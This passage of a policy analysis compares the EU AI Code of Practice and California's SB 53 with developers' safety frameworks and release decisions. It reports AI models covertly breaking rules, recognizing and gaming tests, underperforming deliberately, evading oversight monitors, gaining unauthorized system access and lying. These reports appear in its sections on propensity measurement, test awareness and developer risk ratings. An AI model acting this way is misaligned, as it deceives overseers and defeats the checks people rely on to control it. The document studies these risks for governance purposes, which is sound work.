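Suppose the framework also bars the company from releasing a model that scores 60 or more for autonomy if it covertly breaks rules in more than 0.1 percent of audited runs. This rule is compatible with the Code because it adds a propensity to a criterion based on capability. A limit on rule-breaking could not replace the capability tier.

The model scores 62 on autonomy and breaks rules four times as often as the limit allows, so the company can't release it, whether the margin on the autonomy score is 15 points or 20. Under the Code, the company must make changes and assess the model again. Suppose it retrains the model, and a second audit finds three violations in 5,000 runs, or 0.06 percent. That is below the 0.1 percent limit, but a model with a true rate of 0.155 percent would have three or fewer violations in about one audit in twenty.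 To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below the limit, the company would need about 7,750 runs with no more than three violations, or about 3,000 runs with none.

It is also unclear whether the drop from 0.4 to 0.06 percent after retraining means that the model breaks fewer rules or that it conceals more of what it does. Training on examples of undesirable behavior may make later instances harder to identify, and the Code gives this as an example of a safeguard's limitation that a company should report.

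The company would now have to give the AI Office the audit's result by the day of release, because it could not fully justify its verdict without that result. It should also list a rate above 0.1 percent among the conditions under which its justification would fail. If monitoring after release found a rate of 0.3 percent, the company would have to update its report and bring the risk back to an acceptable level, if necessary by withdrawing the model. The public summary could still omit the exact rate.

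The limit would make a bigger difference in California. Releasing the original model would breach the company's framework, and therefore SB 53. The audit would also be a step the company took to fulfill its framework, so the public report would have to summarize it. A competitor with an identical model but no such limit could release it without breaching SB 53, and might be able to leave its audit out of the public report. The incentive to avoid precise promises therefore extends to limits on propensities. The EU Code does little to counter this incentive because it makes those limits optional.

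### Whether researchers can measure propensities well enough

The drafters had a scientific reason to base tiers on capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes capabilities as independent of context, but propensities as what a model is likely to do "in certain situations". The hypothetical rate of 0.4 percent, or 20 violations in 5,000 runs, therefore depends on the situations in the audit. If all 20 violations occurred in 500 runs where following a rule conflicted with finishing the task, an auditor who left out the other 4,500 runs would report a rate of 4 percent for the same model.

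*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more often when set to reason more, although the size of the effect differed substantially between models.

But a capability score is a poor measure of a model's propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general ability with their safety scores and found a correlation of only about 0.10, which means that differences in ability account for about 1 percent of the variation in safety. The JRC, the European Commission's research center, proposes using both capability triggers and safety benchmarks to assess systemic risks, including loss of control, but acknowledges that the benchmarks are still in development.

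The strongest evidence that propensities are measurable comes from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They adapted item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, in which a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with ability. With propensities, too much can be as harmful as too little. The researchers therefore gave each task a band of suitable levels, from *l* to *u*, and modeled the chance of success as proportional to

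σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*)).

Here *θ* is the model's propensity, *a* determines how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The product is high only when *θ* is inside the band. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. An overcautious model would take the $10, while a reckless one would gamble on the $500. After many such tasks, the researchers can calculate the value of *θ* that best explains a model's successes and failures.

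The study tested six families of language models, using prompts to push them toward either extreme of each propensity. Propensities estimated from one set of tasks predicted behavior on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is good evidence that some propensities are stable enough to measure. But the four studied were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. Covert rule-breaking is harder to measure because it involves concealment.

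*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, citing the EU Code as one of the sources that recommend considering them. The list includes the need for power and Machiavellianism, but not covert rule-breaking or resistance to being shut down. One AI model wrote questions, each with an intended band on a seven-level scale, and another judged the bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 percent of 8,374 questions, and were within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. That may be adequate for research, but a release criterion would need more precision if an error of one level could change the verdict.

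Developers can't avoid these difficulties by asking a model what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers about described scenarios don't show how it will behave when deployed. A criterion should therefore use records of what agents actually did. Realistic tests are difficult to develop, which is why the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that measuring propensities "remains challenging".

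### Models that recognize tests

Even a realistic test may mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify records of AI conversations and agent work as tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The study tested only whether models could tell the difference when asked. It described measuring whether they consider this unprompted and act on it as "a nascent measurement problem".

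Studies disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested in their chains of thought. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that such reasoning had little effect on how open-weight models performed on benchmarks. Both findings may be right, because the studies looked at different behavior. The work by Schoen and colleagues, which is more relevant to an audit of covert rule-breaking, found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models recognizing the test.

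Auditors can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Researchers have studied this with a model trained to add type hints, which are notes about the kinds of data in a program, only when it is being tested. The hints can show that the model has recognized a test even if its reasoning doesn't mention one. Auditors of ordinary models have no such signal and may not even see the reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026) could check for stated awareness in only some of the models it tested, because for many the reasoning was unavailable or available only in summary. The Code should help, since it requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, including to chains of thought where appropriate.

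Models may recognize some tests however well the designers disguise them. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect that any such task was a test.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions will have no consequences. The true rate in the invented example could therefore be higher or lower than 0.4 percent.

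If a company published a detailed description of its audit, later models might learn from it and pass more easily, making the audit less useful. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes research in which fine-tuning models on documents about evaluation design made them score as safer, even though the models never said they were being tested.

Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model may deliberately underperform. The Code's definition of deception includes this, and signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to minimize the risk of it during tests. But a single genuine success shows that a model has an ability, and testers can use training and prompting to reveal hidden abilities. By contrast, no number of runs without a violation can prove that a model won't break rules in a situation the auditors didn't try.

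This is a good reason for a company not to discount a high capability score because of a low rate of rule-breaking. It is a weaker reason for leaving propensities out of the criteria, because a company can block a release when the rate exceeds a limit such as 0.1 percent without treating a lower rate as sufficient for release. If the limit blocked a safe model by mistake, the company would lose the time it took to design a better test.

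A test may also produce no usable result. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated. Under the Code, companies are to allow for extra uncertainty when they can't find an outside evaluator. The Code has no specific rule for an evaluator who tests the model and can't reach a conclusion, but the safety margin must cover the limitations of assessments, so the company should make a similar allowance. An allowance of three points would be enough to put the invented model in the tier.

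## What developers have written under the two laws

In response to the new rules, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second framework for regulators and kept the older one they had written for themselves. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to detail its plans for complying with SB 53. Anthropic said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy.

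OpenAI (2026) announced its own version on May 28, 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its February release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the one the EU Code requires. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards sufficiently minimize that risk. This standard comes from the Code, which OpenAI signed voluntarily. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so putting the standard in this document means California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if OpenAI released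 a model whose risk it had found unacceptable.

OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. California requires a developer's transparency report to summarize the steps the developer took to fulfill its framework. OpenAI therefore arguably has to disclose publicly that it judged the risks acceptable, although it can withhold most of its reasoning.

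The new standard is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it has no exception for a competitor's release. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, so it could still argue after such a release that the risk from its own model remained acceptable.

OpenAI's two documents are hard to separate because the company writes that together they describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that OpenAI has made at least that appendix part of its SB 53 framework. Anthropic separated its documents more clearly by calling its older policy voluntary, which makes it harder for California to enforce anything that appears only in that policy.

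### What a full determination would contain

In August 2025, METR issued a template for a framework under the Code, written as if by an imaginary developer. METR (2025) cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code and does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework. It is still a convenient reference for assessing what companies have published.

For each of the Code's four compulsory risks, METR's developer defines capability tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers. It then judges both the individual risks and the overall risk. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and reassesses it.

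Anthropic has published much of this for the hacking risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it assesses using two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations on its own and develops new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it has not seen the model develop a novel offensive capability, but says the model is getting closer to Tier 2. It also describes the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general use. One program screens the model's internal activity for signs of hacking, and a second reviews whatever the first flags and helps decide whether to block the conversation.

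A full determination would add a forecast and a rule for accepting the risk. An invented example might read: "Mythos 5.1 is in Tier 1, and would be even if the tests had understated its success rate by a third. The company expects to build a Tier 2 model by the middle of 2027. It accepts the present risk because skilled attackers have needed more than 100 hours to get past the safeguards. It would stop accepting the risk if anyone did so in under 20 hours, or if the model devised an attack new to the company's experts." Anthropic may have told the AI Office something similar. If it published such a statement, outsiders could compare it with later events.

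Anthropic uses the words "safety margin" in the system card to describe how it set its safeguards, which block some harmless or borderline requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The Code's margin applies instead to the company's judgment of the risk. Blocking extra requests does not show how wrong the tests could be before that judgment changed.

Biology is a similar case. Teams wrote research plans with Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the plans without it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biological threshold, but the estimate had nearly doubled and he could not tell how high it would have to be to reach that threshold.

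### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

OpenAI's definition of loss of control adds two kinds of incident from SB 53 to the Code's definition. One is a model evading the control of its developer or user, and the other is autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI divides this risk into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations where testers heavily prompt it to.
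- **Tier 2:** The model has about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from those on self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

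The tiers describe what a model can do. One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring systems "if incentivized to do so". A model that did this every day without prompting would be in the same tier as an equally skilled model that never did it. OpenAI's verdict on the two could still differ, because the company also estimates the probability of harm from loss of control and names misalignment as one cause.

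GPT-6 Astra would be difficult to place in a tier. It sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to, but Tier 2 requires reliable evasion. OpenAI writes that its safety margins have included treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, Astra's occasional success would be a reason to put it in Tier 2, unless it clearly fell short in some other way.

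The framework is weaker on harmful manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk too, but OpenAI's public summary contains none, though the company may have given the AI Office more detail. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address manipulation than testing beforehand. But a company that mostly looks for a risk after release will struggle to show that it found the risk acceptable before. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, while the Code normally requires independent evaluators.

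### Anthropic's rating for misalignment

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment separately. Its risk reports of February and August 2026 assess its models together, and the card for each new model then explains whether anything has changed. Anthropic therefore judges this risk in a new model mostly by comparing the model with earlier ones.

In the August report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company tests this partly with LinuxArena, where a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, its model from April. But the company had also started using a stronger monitor, against which Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in 22 percent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9 percent with it. Mythos Preview had reached 15 percent in both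 settings against the old monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been in April.

This comparison is sensible because a company needs to know whether its monitors are keeping up with its models. But it doesn't set a maximum acceptable rate of covert success. If Anthropic accepted each new model for being only slightly stealthier than the last, the rate could rise a long way without crossing any limit. The Code's lighter rules for similarly safe models have the same weakness.

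Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of evidence about behavior in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it had become less certain of them. A safety margin should work this way, with doubt about the evidence leading to a higher rating.

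Anthropic handled doubt differently in its manipulation tests. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range on a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. With a safety margin, an inconclusive score in the Tier 2 range would normally be a reason to treat the model as Tier 2. Anthropic applies this reasoning to known chemical and biological weapons, where it conservatively treats its recent models as having reached the first threshold.

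The higher rating for misalignment had no visible effect on releases. After adopting it, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and, on November 9, Mythos 5.2. Earlier, in June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the risk as "low" when the body of the card gave it as "very low". Readers could not have inferred the correct rating from the release, because Anthropic has released models under both.

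A rating can cover less than it seems to. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview in April. Three days later, the company clarified that some passages covered only failures similar to those it had already identified in the model, not all future alignment risks.

Anthropic also acknowledges limitations of its argument in the August report. Models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. These limitations are close to the conditions for failure that the Code requires in a Model Report. To use them as such, Anthropic would have to attach an observation to each, such as a covert success rate above 30 percent on LinuxArena.

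### Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) found that every company it examined scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. On loss of control, they typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

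In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* compared companies' frameworks with the Code. The frameworks included Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September 22, all issued before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

Meta did not sign the Code, so SB 53 matters more to it. Papadatos found in July 2025 that Meta's framework left out loss of control. If the framework still did so, and also did not cover models circumventing oversight inside the company, it would now break Californian law.

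Mistral AI signed the Code, but it is not among the twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed in December 2025 as having published a frontier safety policy. Mistral had not necessarily broken the Code, which requires signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders could therefore know less about Mistral's acceptance criteria than about those of Meta, which had published a policy but had not signed the Code.

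The public documents of the three developers whose 2025 verdicts are described above compare as follows. The entries for Google DeepMind date from 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Compliance framework, risk reports, Mythos 5.1 card | Governance framework, Astra announcements | *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3, Gemini 3 Pro report |
| How it judges the risk | Capability thresholds, and ratings such as "low" | Risk tiers, and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Critical Capability Levels |
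| Loss of control | Covered, with tiers | Covered, with three mostly exploratory tiers | Misalignment covered, in an "exploratory" way |
| Effect of misalignment findings | Raised the rating in August 2026, but releases continued | Can affect the probability estimate and the safeguards, but not the tier | In the framework before version 3, levels measured ability and not tendency |
| Safety margin | Counted uncertainty against the model when rating misalignment | Promised, with an example but no size | In the framework before version 3, alerts set below the critical levels |
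| Conditions for failure | Publishes limitations of its argument | Promises to document them | No such duty when it issued its 2025 verdicts on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Laws cited | Both | Both | Framework published a week before SB 53 became law |

### How the verdicts have changed since 2025

OpenAI's verdicts have changed the most in substance. It released o3 because it found that the model was not capable enough to reach High, and Astra because it judged the safeguards good enough for a model at Critical, the highest level it defines. OpenAI now accepts a remaining risk that it did not have to assess for o3. The models' greater capability explains this change, since the 2025 framework already required OpenAI to assess safeguards for any model that reached High.

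Anthropic concluded in May 2025 that its concerns about Opus 4's alignment did not amount to a major new risk. It now rates the risk and defends the rating claim by claim, partly because its models have become more capable. Anthropic considered Opus 4 poor at pursuing a misaligned aim on its own, but believes more recent models could act covertly to some extent.

Developers wrote much of the rest because of company policy. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in August it included in them an internal model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. For an unreleased model like this, SB 53 requires only that the developer send confidential summaries to Cal OES.

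In July 2026, Anthropic supported its verdict on Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated very low. The Code allows developers to rely on a previous model's assessment in a similar way, but Anthropic had already done this under its own policy with Opus 4.1 in August 2025, so the law may not be why it did so for Opus 5.

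The laws' influence is easier to see in developers' frameworks than in their verdicts on whether risks are acceptable. OpenAI had largely stopped tracking persuasion and autonomy before the Code appeared, but its 2026 framework covers manipulation and loss of control in language that follows the legal texts. Anthropic listed hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control when it announced its compliance framework. By September 2026, Anthropic also had a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code requires developers to cover but SB 53 does not mention.

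The laws have also changed who is responsible for these decisions and when companies review them. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary now oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI might therefore skip the six-monthly update for a model that had become more deceptive but no more capable, unless the company thought the change had undermined its reasons for accepting the risk.

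Anthropic plays down the effect of SB 53, writing in December 2025 that much of its compliance framework reflected practices it had followed for years. This is plausible for its testing and system cards, but less so for the manipulation threshold, because the Responsible Scaling Policy did not cover manipulation.

### A release rated "Critical"

OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what a model can do before safeguards, so it is not necessarily a reason to withhold the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra describes abilities that essentially match Tier 3, the top tier for hacking in the company's governance framework.

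Neither set of rules prohibits such a release if the company can justify relying on its safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorized activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

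The Code requires a signatory to define at least one tier that its model has not reached. The framework OpenAI published in May has no hacking tier above Tier 3, so OpenAI needed a fourth once Astra reached Tier 3. It may have defined one in the version it gives the AI Office. If not, OpenAI would have no predetermined criterion to make it reconsider as Astra's successors became better at hacking.

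Astra's rating also made misalignment relevant to the verdict. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful hacking by the model "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A model that can break into well-defended systems by itself could do great damage without a human criminal, so its own tendencies matter. But Astra's capability triggered these protections. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level, even though it tried to attack forbidden targets far more often in tests.

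A full determination for Astra would state what could make its risk unacceptable. One obvious condition is theft of the model, which OpenAI evidently considered, because it encrypted the saved copies and isolated its development systems more strictly. Another is people outside the approved group getting past the restrictions often enough to matter, and OpenAI would need to choose a number for how often that is. OpenAI has tested its safeguards against the Hugging Face incident and believes that those on its public products would have prevented it. That is useful evidence about one known attack, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for new ones.

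In 2026, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident while it added monitoring and isolated its test environments, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. Because the pause followed an accident, it gives little indication of what test result would lead the company to withhold a model.

### Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause

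In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, which had applied even if its competitors carried on. The organizers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic still may not proceed with a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. Although it gave up a voluntary promise, a rule with a similar effect still applies to any model it intends to sell in Europe.

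The bar may not cover every model that the promise did. Under Papadatos's narrower reading of the Code, the bar could exclude Model 2 as long as Anthropic keeps the model for internal research.

The bar also depends on how Anthropic defines an acceptable risk. Suppose its limit was a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and it estimated that a new model's risk was one in 1,000. Suppose also that a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model. If the two risks are independent, releasing both models would raise the yearly chance to about one in 500, even though Anthropic might argue that its own release would make little difference because the world would face the danger anyway.

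A company that had not committed to pausing unilaterally could use this argument to justify releasing the model. Under the Code, the argument could help Anthropic only if its acceptance criteria already covered competitors' conduct. Even then, the AI Office could object that such criteria do not ensure that the risk is acceptable.

SB 53 had been in force for more than a month when Anthropic made the change, but the company would presumably say that the duty to publish and justify changes applies only to its compliance framework. In December 2025 it had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. It meant transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and system cards, which it has continued. SB 53 probably did not protect the commitment to pause, which mattered more to whether a dangerous model would be released.

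Anthropic's promise at Seoul to stop if safeguards fell short has no exception for competitors either, but no regulator enforces it.

### What outsiders cannot check

The fullest account of a release decision is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. OpenAI's framework treats this report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names, and says the company also publishes details in system cards. OpenAI probably means that the two reports serve the same purpose and that the system card is the public version, because if they were identical, California's duty to publish would make the full European justification public. SB 53 allows this because it does not require the public report to include the justification or the conditions under which it would fail.

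Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but less than a regulator would need. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the time the Code's drafters suggest for most evaluations. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Part of its evidence came from a source it could not disclose, and it said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacts many of its own measures of research speed from the public risk report.

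A verdict can also depend on a safeguard that isn't working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. That assessment relies partly on the classifiers, so Anthropic's earlier verdicts had probably been too favorable. Under the Code, such a discovery can require a company to send the AI Office an updated Model Report, but the company doesn't have to tell the public that its original justification had failed.

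## The first complaint, the 2026 incidents and the start of EU enforcement

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards its own framework required. This appears to be the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported it on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group could only make its case in public, because only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53.

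### The rule OpenAI called ambiguous

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence for the rating. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it was High and applied the rating as a precaution.

That rating triggers several requirements listed in a table in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. One column describes the harm a capability could lead to, and the next lists the safeguards. For High hacking capability, OpenAI lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model inside the company. The safeguards entry has no further condition, but part of the harm description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".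 Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no person directing it. In that part of the description, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around its technical restrictions could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

OpenAI reads that phrase as a limit on the rule. It wrote in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both High hacking capability and long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

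The two sides largely agree on what OpenAI did. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only by checking records after the model had acted. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the report on such safeguards that its framework calls for. So if the rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably broken it. The dispute is over how a developer may interpret a rule it wrote for itself.

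The wording favors The Midas Project because it gives a reason for the requirement without limiting when the requirement applies. Similarly, a factory rule that requires rails on every platform above two meters, because a worker who slips in wet weather could die, still applies on dry days. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

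OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to be able to sabotage a company from within. The wording also seemed unclear before anyone had a stake in it. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High hacking capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

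A second table in the framework could hurt or help OpenAI, depending on how it is read. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. Taken alone, that sentence would cover GPT-5.3-Codex on two grounds, because OpenAI also rated the model High in biology, and it would cover earlier models with that biology rating. But because the sentence appears in the row on long-range autonomy, it may apply only to models that have that capability. The column's heading, "Potential response", weakens the sentence on either reading.

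The disputed safeguards concern OpenAI's own use of the model, so public release did not trigger them. Any breach would have begun when OpenAI's staff started using the model on a large scale, possibly before February 5. SB 53 would still apply, because a developer has to comply with its own framework at all times, not only when it deploys a model.

### Whether OpenAI met the rule as it reads it

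In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had broken its framework even under OpenAI's own interpretation of it. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule out that level of capability. By the same standard, it would have had to rule out long-range autonomy before dropping the safeguards.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model was capable of long-range autonomy because, by its own account, it had no robust tests or thresholds for that ability. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in these tests, which is a weaker finding than ruling it out, and that internal experts had confirmed the result.

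Other evidence in the card supports the opposite conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself concluded from its simulated network attacks that the model had "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than any other model Apollo had tested, although it rarely acted covertly. Apollo warned that such gains might reduce confidence in arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable.

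None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as the framework defines it. A model that can work for days on an assigned task may be unable to run an attack alone, particularly one that depends on deceiving people. But the framework doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough, so OpenAI had to set that standard as well as interpret the rule.

A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI clarified its rule or changed it, because a developer has to publish and justify any material change to its framework. OpenAI wrote that it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions, which suggests a clarification. Calvin thought the company should have followed its plan or updated it before the release. If a developer can wait until a rule becomes inconvenient to say what it meant, the duty to comply doesn't restrain it much. But penalizing every badly drafted sentence would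 encourage companies to make fewer written commitments.

### Other developers' readings

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents The Midas Project's view of the OpenAI case alongside similar disputes. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually precise limit on a model's tendency to lie. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

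SB 53 was not yet in force, so this release could not have breached it. But the release gives reason to doubt that numerical limits would settle such disputes, because nobody disagreed about the score or the limit, and xAI avoided the limit by narrowing the set of models it covered. Gallagher objects that lying is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do.

On February 12, 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google shipped a new version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations, then added that further tests had confirmed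 the update was safe to launch. The next week it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days without a published assessment.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under it. A company under this pressure can arrive at such readings without lying, by settling each doubtful point in favor of release.

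### What came of the complaint

The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026 it had apparently announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have been investigating, or may have thought that an arguable breach would make a bad first case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that OpenAI complied.

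Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Mowshowitz was just as sure that OpenAI was in the wrong, but he noted the awkward consequence that the law would punish OpenAI for writing a good commitment and for admitting that it had not met it. He added that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid fines of a few million dollars.

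OpenAI's later conduct suggests that he was right about the incentive. The Frontier Governance Framework, which the company announced in May as its framework for SB 53, has a hacking tier that closely matches the old High level. OpenAI attaches no specific safeguard against misalignment to that tier, but promises in general terms to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The disputed rule remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach, not the document the law requires. The change would make a second complaint of this kind harder to bring, whatever OpenAI's reason for it.

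### The Hugging Face incident and California's reporting rule

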